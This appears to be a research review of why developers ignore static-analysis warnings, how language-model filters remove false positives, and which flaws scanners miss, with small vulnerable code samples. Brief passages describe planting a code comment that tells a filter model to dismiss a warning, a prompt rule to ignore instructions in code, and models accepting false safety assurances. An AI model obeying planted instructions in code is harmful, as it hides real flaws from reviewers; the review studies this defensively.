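Most of the evidence on why programmers ignore warnings comes from asking them. In 2013, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 20 developers about the usability of static analysis tools. *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts* (Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) cites three obstacles from that study: the high number of false positives, warnings that are hard to understand, and the lack of automatic fixes.

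Later papers have mostly repeated the complaint about false positives. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers from two large databases. More than two thirds mentioned false positives as a problem for developers. Poorly presented output came second, in just over half as many papers, followed by slow setup, having to fix each flaw by hand and disruption to the working day. Some papers described teams that used their scanner less and less until it no longer served its purpose.

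This is a count of papers that mention a problem, not a measure of how often false positives led anyone to overlook a correct warning. Papers in a field also cite one another, so the 60 mentions are not independent observations.

Vassallo and colleagues surveyed 56 developers, interviewed 11 more from industry and examined 176 open-source projects. Their respondents said they rarely ignore a tool's suggestions, whether they are writing code, reviewing it or checking automated build results. This seems inconsistent with an older result they mention, from Kim and Ernst (2007), that programmers removed only about 10% of warnings while fixing bugs. One possible explanation is that the survey excluded people who did not use the tools, discarding two such responses, so developers who had given up on static analysis in frustration would not appear in the results. People may also describe themselves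 as more diligent than they are.

In the survey, 71% of developers said they pay attention to different kinds of warning in different situations. Some look at style warnings during code review and leave warnings about possible bugs to the automated build. Most (78%) run the tool with the same settings everywhere, so they sort the warnings themselves. A reviewer who looks for style problems during code review could therefore skip a correct security warning there, even if the tool had never given a false alarm.

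### Which warnings people dismiss

For a better test than a survey, one can look at the warnings that developers have actually dismissed. FindBugs and its successor SpotBugs, two analyzers for Java, let a programmer silence a warning permanently, either in a configuration file or with an annotation in the code:

```java
@SuppressFBWarnings("EI_EXPOSE_REP")
public Date[] getHolidays() {
    return holidays;
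}
```

The silenced warning is about the third line, which returns the program's own list of dates, so any code that calls this function can change the list. If all the callers belong to the same program and none of them changes the list, the programmer may see no reason to return a copy.

Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, searched 1,425 open-source projects that used these tools. They found silenced warnings in the configuration files of 168 projects and in the code of 91. Two of them then examined a random sample of each kind and worked out why the developers had silenced the warning:

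| Reason | Configuration files (368) | Annotations (340) |
|---|---|---|
| The tool was simply wrong | 5% | 4% |
| The tool's assumptions did not fit this case, or the fix was not worth the effort | 40% | 34% |
| The code was only for testing | 7% | 16% |
| The code was outside the scope of the analysis, such as automatically generated files | 21% | 11% |
| The warning was correct and easy to fix | 14% | 28% |
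| The warning was correct but needed major changes | 13% | 6% |

Liargkovas and colleagues conclude that false positives account for only a small part of the silenced warnings, but this depends on their narrow definition of a false positive. Many of the warnings in the second row might count as false in other studies, such as the one by Sajadi and colleagues, where code was safe because of facts the tool had not considered. The first two rows add up to 45% for configuration files and 38% for annotations.

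The last two rows depend less on the definition. Together they show that 27% of the warnings silenced in configuration files, and 34% of those silenced by annotation, were correct. So developers do dismiss correct warnings, as we would expect from fatigue, but fatigue is a poor explanation for most of these cases. Someone who writes an annotation for a single warning has at least noticed it, and has probably decided that fixing it can wait. The study also has little to do with security. Only 4% of the warnings silenced in configuration files were about security, perhaps because these tools have few security rules. The study also could not detect warnings that people ignored without silencing them.

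*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at the appliance maker Beko in which developers had to label every comment from a review tool, so they could not ignore any silently. The tool was a bot running on GPT-4, not a scanner. Developers labelled 73.8% of its 1,408 comments as resolved and 21.3% as "Won't Fix", which meant that the comment was faulty or that they could not carry it out. They closed the other 4.9% for different reasons, so 26.2% of the comments led to no action.

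The share of resolved comments ranged from 55% in one project to 90% in another, with the same bot. Nobody checked whether the rejected 26.2% of comments were correct, so they could point to many real flaws or hardly any. Cihan and colleagues also note that some authors may have chosen "resolved" without changing anything.

When no rule requires a response, most unresolved review comments get no reply. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers had posted in 341 open-source Python projects. Project members marked 72.9% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67.2% of those from Cursor and 54.8% of those from OpenAI's Codex. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 had received a reply.

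The researchers read 470 of the discussions. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment but forgot or didn't bother to mark it as resolved. In 112, the developer said the code was intentional, and in 67 the suggestion was wrong. Other developers postponed the work, passed it to someone else or disagreed. So developers had not ignored all the unresolved comments. When they gave a reason for leaving a comment alone, the AI had more often lacked information about the project's intentions than made a plain mistake. The 93% without a reply fit the fatigue argument better, but the records do not show whether anyone read them.

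### Practitioners who prefer too many warnings

For *False negative* (2023), Ami, Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners for about an hour each. Nearly all said they would rather have more false positives than miss a vulnerability. A developer of automobile sensors, who had seen a single bug cost millions, did not mind ten false positives. A healthcare developer would accept five for each additional flaw found. Some considered a tool usable even if 80% or more of its warnings were false, although research papers commonly put the limit at 20%.

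*Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Bennett, Hall and colleagues, 2024) supports this with a survey. Among developers who had changed their scanner's rules, 88% gave detecting more vulnerabilities as their first or second reason, while only about a fifth ranked reducing the number of warnings that highly. They had also switched rules on more often than off. However, more than half of the scanner users surveyed had never changed the rules, so these answers come from the more committed minority.

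The interviewees' experiences with their own tools show that this tolerance has limits. One, who worked on a Java application server, was willing to read through 100 false positives if there were real flaws among them. But when the team tried scanners, every warning was false, and it stopped using them. A web server has to process strange-looking requests, and scanners made for ordinary web applications treat that as a flaw. Another interviewee had seen a tool for which 20% of the warnings were correct and told the company that it was a waste of time, while a third was still using a tool with the same figures.

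One interviewee, who worked on software for law enforcement, wanted a noisier tool and thought that a large number of false positives usually meant the tool was doing its job. But the same person warned that a developer can see a new warning, find it "close enough to something you've seen in the past" and dismiss it without a proper look. According to the fatigue argument, this is how real flaws get missed.

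The interviews have two other weaknesses as evidence against the fatigue argument. The practitioners said that finding real vulnerabilities mattered most to them, but they had mostly chosen their scanners for reputation, price or convenience, and only one had compared several by testing them. Most were also not very worried about flaws the scanner might miss, because they expected human reviewers to find them, even though they had given reviewers' blind spots as a reason to use a scanner. More generally, people can sincerely prefer a tool that warns too often and still read its later warnings less carefully than its early ones.

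### Warnings that arrive late, or belong to nobody

Facebook's early experience with Infer, its own static analyzer, suggests that false positives are often not the main reason developers ignore warnings. At first, Infer ran on the company's whole Android codebase every night and produced a list of possible bugs. The Infer team checked the warnings by hand and believed that fewer than 20% were false. It then assigned 20 to 30 warnings to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but they fixed almost none.

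The team then moved the warnings into code review. Infer ran on each proposed change and posted its warnings as comments, usually within 15 to 20 minutes. By default, it reported only problems that the change had introduced. Developers then fixed more than 70% of these problems, even though the analysis and its false positive rate had not changed.

Facebook's developers gave two reasons for ignoring warnings from the nightly list. Each warning interrupted their current work and required them to think their way back into a different piece of code. It was also often unclear who should deal with a warning, because the person who had written the code might have moved to other work or left the company. A comment on a new change, by contrast, goes to the person who has just written it. Facebook sent security warnings to an on-call security engineer, who could then comment on the change.

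This was not a controlled experiment, and the people reporting it had built the tool. The old code on the nightly list was already in use, so developers may have reasoned that a bug nobody had noticed could wait. Infer's warnings were also mainly about crashes and similar faults, not attacks. Still, a rise from almost nothing to 70% is very large, and fewer false positives cannot explain it. The episode doesn't show how developers would have responded if 80% of the comments had been wrong.

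Unclear wording is another reason reviewers ignore warnings. At Google, developers stopped reporting a correct check as faulty once the team reworded its message. Several practitioners in Ami and colleagues' study wanted warnings to explain why the tool had flagged the code and how to fix it. In Cynthia and colleagues' study, comments were most likely to lead to action when they included a ready-made code change, and less likely when they were long and complicated. The type of problem may explain part of that difference, since it is easier to attach a ready-made change to a comment about a simple mistake.

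### Correct findings can pile up too

False positives are not the only trouble, because even when a tool is nearly always right, most of its findings can go unfixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of vulnerabilities that its AI models have found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted the entries in November 2026 and found 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the maintainers of the affected projects, so about 4% had been fixed.

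Many of the findings seem correct. Anthropic says on its dashboard that outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. It describes human triage and review as the step that limits the pace.

However, not all of the unfixed findings in the ledger are correct. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, and warns that some may be false positives. At an earlier count, when there were 202 fixes in 113 projects, VulnCheck noted that withdrawn and duplicate findings outnumbered fixed ones, and questioned the accuracy of Anthropic's figures. It cited curl, a widely used data-transfer program, where five reported findings had yielded one real vulnerability. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company lowered its totals in November after discovering that many reports were duplicates. Some maintainers may also have been working on a fix when VulnCheck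 counted. The ledger shows that findings can arrive much faster than people can deal with them, but not how much of the backlog is real flaws.

### More code for each reviewer

Generated code adds to the number of warnings even if the tools stay the same. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set out to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, and about 90% were labeled as AI-written. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

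Reviewers kept up partly by leaving more pull requests unreviewed. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that received automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

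He and colleagues did not count scanner warnings, but the median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. If a scanner gave as many warnings per line as before, each reviewer would have had more than twice as many to handle. The study covers only one company, which is unusual because it put no limit on spending for AI tools. The researchers found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reverted, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weak evidence about security, because a vulnerable program can work normally for years without giving anyone a reason to revert it.

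When reviewers are short of time, false positives do harm even if nobody loses trust in the tool. The warnings about the 1,080 GPT-4o programs make it possible to work out how much. Suppose that reviewers choose warnings at random and judge each one correctly:

| Warnings the reviewers have time to check | Flaws found with CodeQL | Flaws found with Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 52 |
| 200 | 134 | 104 |
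| All of them (213 for CodeQL, 437 for Semgrep) | 143 | 227 |

Reviewers who have time to check only 100 or 200 warnings find more flaws with CodeQL, because fewer of its warnings are wrong. Once they can check more than about 275, they find more with Semgrep, because CodeQL has no warnings left to check. This may be why experienced people disagree about false positives. The practitioners who would gladly read through 100 false positives assume they will have the time. The tool that finds more flaws is better for reviewers who do, but someone with twice as many pull requests as last year is better off with the tool that is right more often.

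Fatigue from false positives would favour CodeQL further, but it would have to be strong to matter as much as the shortage of time. If reviewers had time for every warning and acted on 60% of Semgrep's correct ones, they would have to act on 95% of CodeQL's to fix as many flaws. None of the developer studies measured these rates for the same people using both a more precise and a less precise tool, so it is unknown whether false positives reduce attention to correct warnings by close to that much.

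The calculation also assumes that reducing false positives means missing more flaws, as happens when a reviewer chooses CodeQL over Semgrep or a stricter setting over a looser one. A filter that removed only false positives would help reviewers regardless of how much time they had.

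## Using language models to filter warnings

Such filters usually place a language model between the scanner and the reviewer. The model processes each warning with the surrounding code and dismisses those it classifies as false. This should help, since code that CodeQL flags by mistake is often safe because of something elsewhere in the program, such as an earlier check or a restriction to administrators, and a model can take this into account without a special rule for each case.

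The model also dismisses some correct warnings, so reviewers miss flaws that the scanner found. If a scanner reports a share *r* of the real flaws and the filter dismisses a share *d* of the correct warnings, the combined recall is *r*(1 − *d*). On the GPT-4o programs, a filter that dismissed 22% of CodeQL's correct warnings would have lowered recall from 0.34 to 0.27. Judging a filter therefore requires knowing both *d* and the number of false positives it removes.

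### How ZeroFalse judges a warning

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroFalse*, describe a typical pipeline. One of their examples comes from the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of small Java web programs for testing scanners. In simplified form:

```java
String param = request.getHeader("name");
List<String> values = new ArrayList<>();
values.add("safe");
values.add(param);
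values.add("moresafe");
values.remove(0);
String bar = values.get(1);
String sql = "INSERT INTO users VALUES ('foo', '" + bar + "')";
```

The visitor's text goes into the list. The program then deletes the first entry and reads the second of the two that remain, which is always the fixed word `moresafe`. CodeQL does not keep track of positions in the list, so it warns of SQL injection. ZeroFalse handles the warning as follows:

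1. It takes the rule, the CWE number, the message and the path from source to sink out of CodeQL's report.
2. It collects the code along that path. If two steps are in the same function, it includes the lines between them, and if the path crosses into another function, it adds that function's signature and the call.
3. It labels each step with CodeQL's description of the operation, for instance that `getHeader` brings in outside text.
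4. It inserts all this into a fixed prompt, along with 10 to 20 rules about the weakness in question. The rules list risky patterns, safe ones, and operations that people often mistake for protection. The prompt also tells the model to ignore any instructions it finds in the code.
5. The model returns a verdict and a confidence level in a fixed format, and ZeroFalse stores the prompt and the answer.

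With the lines between the steps in view, a model can work out what the list contains and dismiss the warning.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested ten models on 1,974 CodeQL warnings from the benchmark and 58 from seven open-source Java projects. Of the 58, 35 were false and 23 were real. GPT-5 dismissed 32 of the false warnings and none of the real ones. The smaller gpt-oss-20b dismissed 33 false warnings but also 5 real ones (22% of the real warnings). Gemini 2.5 Pro dismissed no real warnings, but only 8 of the false ones.

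These counts follow from the published precision and recall, which measure how well a model finds false positives. Precision here is the share of dismissed warnings that were false, and on its own it is a poor guide to *d*. gpt-oss-20b had a precision of about 87% on both sets, but it dismissed about 5% of the real warnings on the benchmark, where real warnings outnumber false ones by almost three to one, and 22% on the open-source projects.

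GPT-5 kept all 23 real warnings, but that is a small sample. A filter that dismisses 12% of real warnings would have about a 5% chance of keeping all 23. Eleven of the 23 also came from a single project, so they are not independent tests. Iranmanesh and colleagues labelled the warnings by comparing each project with the fix for one known vulnerability, so a warning about any other real flaw would have counted as false.

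### False positives removed, real flaws lost

Other researchers have built filters on the same principle. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (Agrawal and Ahi, 2025) combines Semgrep with a version of the small open model Llama 3 further trained on security data. *Memoir* (Guan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has a model build a library of reasons why past warnings were false and look up the most relevant ones for each new warning. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares several filters at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The best, LLM4PFA, works out whether the program can follow the path in the warning. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) uses coding agents, which can open other files in the project before deciding whether a warning is false.

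| Study | Model | Test set | False warnings removed | Real warnings dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | GPT-5 | 58 warnings, 7 Java projects | 91% | 0 of 23 |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | The same | 94% | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| Agrawal and Ahi | Llama 3 8B | 350 warnings, 25 projects | 91% (225 cut to 20) | Not reported separately |
| Guan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 133 warnings, Java projects | 100% | 3 of 6 (50%) |
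| Du and colleagues | Claude Opus 4 | 433 warnings at Tencent | 94% | 12% of 105 |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-4o | The same | 98% | 25% of 105 |
| Xiong and Zhang | Claude Sonnet 4 | OWASP Benchmark | About 94% | 314 of 1,411 (22%) |

All of these filters remove more than 90% of the false warnings, but their losses range from nothing to half of the real ones.

It is unclear how many correct warnings SAST-Genius dismisses. The tool reported 170 real flaws, 45 more than Semgrep, so its model must also have searched for flaws itself. Agrawal and Ahi give its recall as 100% of 170 known flaws, which would mean that it dismissed no correct warnings. But this total matches the number of real flaws the tool reported, so the list of known flaws may include few that it missed. If so, the list can't be used to detect wrongly dismissed warnings. Agrawal and Ahi nevertheless recommend suppressing every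 warning that the model judges false. They also point out that an attacker could plant a comment in the code telling the model to dismiss a warning.

Memoir's main result is an F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, of 98.8% for finding false positives. A filter that dismissed every warning would score 97.7%, because 127 of the 133 warnings in the test set were false. One variant of Memoir did dismiss every warning after adding new cases to its library without verifying them. The paper's discussion of this variant includes the words "if the actual results show the same pattern", so these figures may not be final.

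Guan and colleagues also ran Memoir on warnings at Tencent, where it cut CodeQL's false positives from 30 to 6 and those of a second scanner, XCheck, from 149 to 8. They do not report how many real warnings it dismissed, but the number can be estimated from the published precision. CodeQL's precision rose from 42% to 68%, which implies about 22 real warnings before filtering and 13 after. The same calculation for XCheck gives about 277 before and 45 after. If precision has its usual meaning here, Memoir dismissed about 40% of CodeQL's real warnings and more than 80% of XCheck's.

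Du and colleagues had better data, because developers and then a second group of reviewers had already judged each warning as part of their normal work. The warnings were about null pointers, out-of-bounds access and division by zero. Asking a model for a verdict with a basic prompt worked badly. GPT-4o removed 45% of the false warnings but also dismissed 34% of the real ones. LLM4PFA did much better, but with every model it kept fewer than the 90% of real bugs that companies expect a filter to keep. Du and colleagues conclude that LLM4PFA could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of manual review but not both. The warnings that every method got wrong were typically in long functions with many conditions.

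The share of real flaws that Xiong and Zhang's agent wrongly dismissed depended heavily on the kind of flaw. It dismissed about 1% of SQL injection flaws and 0.4% of cross-site scripting flaws, but 84.5% of those involving weak hashing, 77% each of those involving weak cryptography and trust boundary violations (where a program mixes trusted and untrusted data), and 50% of those involving cookies without a security setting. The agent often treated warnings of these last four kinds as advice on good practice rather than as real flaws. They accounted for about 289 of the 314 real flaws it dismissed, and it dismissed only about 2% of all other real flaws. A team could therefore send those four kinds of warning straight to a reviewer and filter the rest, although it would then have to read the false positives among them too.

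The OWASP programs are artificial, but Xiong and Zhang also tested agents on two samples, each of 50 CodeQL warnings from real projects. On recent C and C++ code, the agent with Claude Sonnet 4 removed 21 of 22 false warnings and dismissed only 1 of 28 real ones. On older Java projects, another agent with GPT-5 removed 93% of the false warnings but dismissed 12 of 18 real ones. With Claude Sonnet 4, the same agent dismissed 2 of 19 real warnings but removed only 68% of the false ones. One person labeled most of the Java warnings, and the samples are small. Even so, good results with one model and one kind of code are weak evidence for how another combination will perform. Xiong and Zhang advise against suppressing warnings automatically.

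Companies that use such filters do not always publish how often they dismiss real flaws. Red Hat described its system in June 2026, with about 8,000 labelled findings to learn from, but did not give this rate. The models in the table are more than a year old, and newer ones may dismiss fewer real flaws. None of the studies looked specifically at generated code.

### What a filter does to 1,000 warnings

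Suppose a scanner gives 1,000 warnings, of which 90 are real, and a filter removes 90% of the false ones and 5% of the real ones. The filter dismisses 819 of the 910 false warnings and, on average, 4.5 of the 90 real ones. About 177 warnings remain, 85.5 of them real, so precision rises from 9% to 48%. At 10 minutes per warning, the time a round of review took at Tencent, review time falls from 167 hours to 29.

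Reviewers find more flaws with this filter if they would otherwise have read less than 95% of the original list, and fewer if they would have read more. If they have time for 170 warnings and choose at random, they find about 15 flaws in the unfiltered list and 82 in the filtered one. To find 85.5 flaws without the filter, they would have to read 950 warnings.

The same calculation with the higher losses from the studies gives:

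| Real warnings dismissed | Warnings left | Real ones left | Precision | Unfiltered warnings to read for the same number of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 177 | 85.5 | 48% | 950 |
| 22% | 161 | 70 | 44% | 780 |
| 50% | 136 | 45 | 33% | 500 |

Even the filter that loses half of the real warnings helps a team that would have read fewer than 500 warnings without it. If the fatigue argument is right and false positives also make reviewers less attentive, the filter helps even more. Any filter that dismisses real warnings harms a team that would have read them all, unless the team uses the saved time to find other flaws.

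A team cannot easily measure how many real warnings its filter loses by checking the dismissed ones. In the example with a 5% loss, only about 1 in 180 dismissed warnings is real, so a random sample of 100 would more likely than not contain none. Running the filter on warnings known to be correct is more efficient. To show with 95% confidence that the filter dismisses fewer than 5% of real warnings, the team would need to test at least 59 and find that the filter keeps them all, whereas Memoir's benchmark test had six.

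### False assurances and false alarms

A filter's verdict also depends on the information the model gets from the analysis tool. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models respond when that information is wrong. They wrote an analyzer for C and C++ that produces two kinds of notes about risky operations, assurances that a check protects the operation and alarms that a check is missing.

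They then took pairs of functions from PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities and their fixes. Each pair consists of a function with a vulnerability and the same function after the repair. One of them, much simplified, looks like this before the repair:

```c
int pps_id = read_number(stream);
if (pps_id > 255)
    return -1;
use(table[pps_id]);
```

A negative number passes the check, and the last line then reads memory outside the table. The repair adds a test for `pps_id < 0`. An example of a false assurance about the vulnerable version is that line 3 checks for negative numbers, when it only contains `return -1`. An example of a false alarm about the repaired version is that it has no check for negative numbers. A model can find either error by reading the function.

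Liu and Gao had models decide whether each function was vulnerable under six conditions: no notes, all the true notes, true notes about the operations that the repair affected, true notes about other operations, false assurances, and false alarms. They compared the false notes with true notes about the same operations, so the difference in verdicts comes from whether the notes are true. The study covered 916 pairs, eleven model configurations from four vendors, and 16,572 audits.

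Adding all the true notes raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. DeepSeek's model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes, but 64% with false assurances. In a later round with seven new models, false assurances caused significant drops of 13 to 19 points in four of them. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the eleven configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm made the model look for the check and find it.

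Accuracy alone can hide this effect, since a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to move. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note shifted verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket uses the vulnerable functions and the second the repaired ones. The result would be zero if models followed both kinds of note equally. The researchers devised this measure after seeing the first four configurations, so they wrote down their prediction before running the seven new models. The measure averaged +0.16 across those seven (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24) and was positive for six of them.

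Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao directly asked it to check each claim, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. This suggests that it could usually recognize a false assurance but often did not check.

Changing the instructions did not reliably solve this. Presenting assurances as claims that the model still had to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions Liu and Gao used to develop the idea, but on new functions the gain shrank to 7 points and was no longer significant. Adding a separate call, in which the model checks each claim against the code before the audit, worked better. The audit then lists the claims that turned out to be wrong. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not lower detection when the assurances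 were true. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points and not significant. The method also doubles the number of calls.

The results are partly encouraging for triage, because a filter's main job is to examine alarms and the models usually checked them. But pipelines also give the model information that suggests the code is safe. ZeroFalse, for example, marks steps where the program may have cleaned the input. If such a label is wrong, the model may accept it and dismiss a real flaw, so it makes sense to verify claims of safety in a separate call before asking for a verdict.

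When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check true alarms, it rejected 45% of them. A true alarm in this study means only that the function lacks a guarantee, which is not always a vulnerability. Still, a filter loses real flaws by making the same mistake.

The study used short functions in isolation and notes from a purpose-built analyzer, so the effect could be larger or smaller with a commercial scanner. It shows what can go wrong before a warning reaches a reviewer, but its subjects were models, so whether people defer to tools in the same way needs separate evidence.

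### Triage time and trust among 12 developers

There is little evidence on how filtering affects the people who read the remaining warnings. Du and colleagues report that a model's written explanation cut the time to check a warning from about 10 minutes to 3, even if the explanation contained some errors. Explanations would also save time if the model dismissed no warnings, but Du and colleagues do not report whether the faster decisions were as accurate.

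*LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (Lin, 2025) reports a small user study of AdaTaint, a tool that uses a language model to identify which functions in a project are sources and sinks, and then filters the warnings. Twelve professional developers, with an average of 4.2 years of experience, sorted warnings from an ordinary analyzer and from AdaTaint. They spent an average of 29.1 seconds per warning with AdaTaint, compared with 42.3 seconds with the ordinary analyzer, and their average trust in the warnings was 4.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.7.

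Lin does not report how often the developers' decisions were correct, so the time saved could reflect clearer warnings or less careful reading. The two tools also gave different warnings, and AdaTaint's may simply have been easier to judge. The times are much shorter than the 10 minutes at Tencent, which suggests that the tasks were simple. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the study had 12 participants and published no measure of how much they varied.

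The higher trust may be justified, since in Lin's benchmark tests the filter raised precision from 68.4% to 84.3% while recall fell only from 76.2% to 75.4%. But the developers could not have judged this themselves, because they could see that fewer of the warnings were false but could not see any real flaws that the filter had dismissed.

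## What scanners miss in generated code

A filter only removes warnings, so it cannot help with flaws the scanner never reported, such as the two thirds that CodeQL missed in the GPT-4o programs. Scanners miss flaws for several reasons, and the reason determines whether a better tool would help or the reviewer has to find the flaw unaided.

### Why there is no warning

The simplest reason is that the tool has no rule for the flaw. This Python function prepares a password for storage:

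```python
def hash_password(password, salt):
    return hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", password, salt, 1000)
```

`pbkdf2_hmac` hashes the password repeatedly to slow down anyone who steals the database and tries to guess passwords. Current guidance calls for hundreds of thousands of rounds, but this code uses 1,000. Because the function itself is appropriate, a scanner will warn about this code only if it has a rule that checks the number of rounds.

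In other cases a rule exists, but the analysis loses track of the data:

```python
def request_cleanup():
    jobs.put(request.form["path"])

def worker():
    os.remove(jobs.get())
```

Scanners can miss a flaw that is split between two functions. For example, one function puts a file name from a visitor into a queue, and another, running in the background, takes the name out and deletes the file, so a visitor can delete files that the program needs. A tool may list `request.form` as a source and `os.remove` as a sink, but it finds no path between them unless it also has a record of how the queue connects the two functions. Data that a program stores in a database and reads back later can cause the same problem. Scanners can also miss flaws that span much less code. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* describes a flaw that CodeQL missed in generated code,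 which requests memory and uses it immediately without checking that the request succeeded.

Some flaws appear only when the program runs. Code that unpacks a compressed file can look fine line by line, yet a small archive that expands to a terabyte may fill the server's disk. The danger depends on the file and the server's limits, which may both be absent from the source code.

Scanners also miss flaws that depend on what the program should do. If an online shop lets a customer use the same discount code twice, that may be a mistake or an intended promotion, and the code is the same either way. These flaws include authorization failures, where a program lets people do things they have no right to do, which have topped OWASP's list of web application risks since 2021.

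The code may also break a rule that exists only within one project. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in a plugin for the chat program Mattermost. The plugin's functions for deleting and editing a comment check that the user owns the comment, but the function for restoring a deleted comment does not. No general rule requires that check, so a reviewer would have to read the neighbouring functions to learn that it is expected in this project.

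### Any customer's invoice

Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, illustrate missing authorization with a web application that stores invoices for many customers. When a customer opens an invoice, this code runs:

```python
@app.get("/api/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    return Invoice.query.filter(Invoice.id == invoice_id).first()
```

`@login_required` blocks visitors who have not logged in. The last line fetches the invoice whose number appears in the web address. The code never checks whose invoice it is, so a customer looking at invoice 1041 can change the address to 1042 and read another customer's invoice.

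A pattern rule about access control typically looks for functions that answer web requests without a guard. This function has a very common guard, so the rule does not match. Data-flow analysis also misses the flaw. The number in the address is tainted and reaches a database query, but the query library passes it separately from the command, so the tool correctly finds no SQL injection.

The repair adds a condition to the query:

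```python
    return Invoice.query.filter(
        Invoice.id == invoice_id,
        Invoice.account_id == current_user.id).first()
```

In the repaired code, the invoice number still passes from the URL to the query. A data-flow rule that flagged every lookup using a number supplied by the visitor would therefore flag the repaired code too, along with every shop page that shows a product by its number.

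To see the fault, a reviewer must know that in this application each invoice belongs to one account and only that account may read it. Duarte and colleagues point out that the same code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. The reviewer must also know that `@login_required` checks only that the visitor has logged in, and that no other part of the program limits the query to the customer's own invoices. Such a limit could be in the database or in code that runs before every request, so the changed lines would not show it. A reviewer can check for the fault by imagining the same request coming from a second customer's account, or by sending it.

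### Checks on the wrong thing

Finding a check is not enough, because it may restrict nothing. One of the flaws that Yang and colleagues found was in a business-intelligence program whose users can delete their own access tokens, which other software uses to log in on their behalf. Simplified, the code looks like this:

```typescript
if (ability.cannot("delete", subject("PersonalAccessToken", {
      userUuid: account.user.id, tokenUuid })))
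  throw new ForbiddenError();
await tokens.delete(tokenUuid);
```

The code calls a permission library to check whether the user may delete a token with the given owner and number. But it takes the owner from the requester's account, when it should read the owner from the stored token. The requester is therefore always listed as the owner, and the check always passes. Anyone with an account who learns the number of another user's token can delete that token.

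The researchers showed this code to the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and asked it to find authorization flaws, and it reported none. When they asked whether the code restricted deletion, the model cited the check.

The researchers' own tool, FLINT, uses a language model to list the records that a request can reach and the checks that seem to protect them. A conventional analysis then traces where the values in each check come from. FLINT found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications, and the researchers confirmed each with a working attack. Only 40 of the 112 had no check. In 41, the program checked the wrong object. In most of the others, it relied on an identity that the attacker could choose, did not stop the request when the check failed, or required too weak a permission.

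Conventional scanners do very badly on flaws like these. Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published access-control vulnerabilities from 25 web applications. CodeQL and Semgrep found none of them. Semgrep gave 6,398 warnings on the same code, but only 66 were in the right files or about the right web address. Yang and colleagues tested scanners on a different set of 69 flaws, each paired with its repair. Semgrep flagged 17.1% of the vulnerable versions and 16.2% of the repaired ones. CodeQL flagged none of either, because it had no suitable query for these languages.

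Neither study focused specifically on generated code. But a model that writes an endpoint from a short request has the same difficulty as the reviewer, because the request may not specify who owns what.

### Clean scans followed by attacks

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, measured how often programs with no scanner warnings are open to attack. They took 1,355 Python samples from three security collections: 810 from RedCode, a benchmark of risky code for testing coding agents; 424 from CyberNative, which contains vulnerable code written by a language model; and 121 from SecurityEval, a set of programming tasks that invite particular weaknesses. Bandit or Semgrep gave at least one warning for 701 samples, and neither gave any for the other 654.

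OpenAI's small model gpt-5.4-nano then examined each of the 654 files five times, looking up the official definition of a weakness before reporting it. The researchers kept suspected weaknesses that appeared in at least three of the five runs, which left 394 in 235 files.

For each suspected flaw, the same model wrote and ran attacks in an isolated container without network access. It again had five runs, and a flaw counted as confirmed if at least three produced evidence of a successful attack. Of the 394 suspected flaws, the model confirmed 120, partly confirmed 20, could not trigger 208, and reached no conclusion on 46.

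Of the 654 files with clean scans, 83 (12.69%) had confirmed flaws. Including those with partly confirmed flaws, the total is 95 files (14.53%), or about one in seven.

| Weakness | Confirmed cases | Did either scanner warn about it in other samples? |
|---|---|---|
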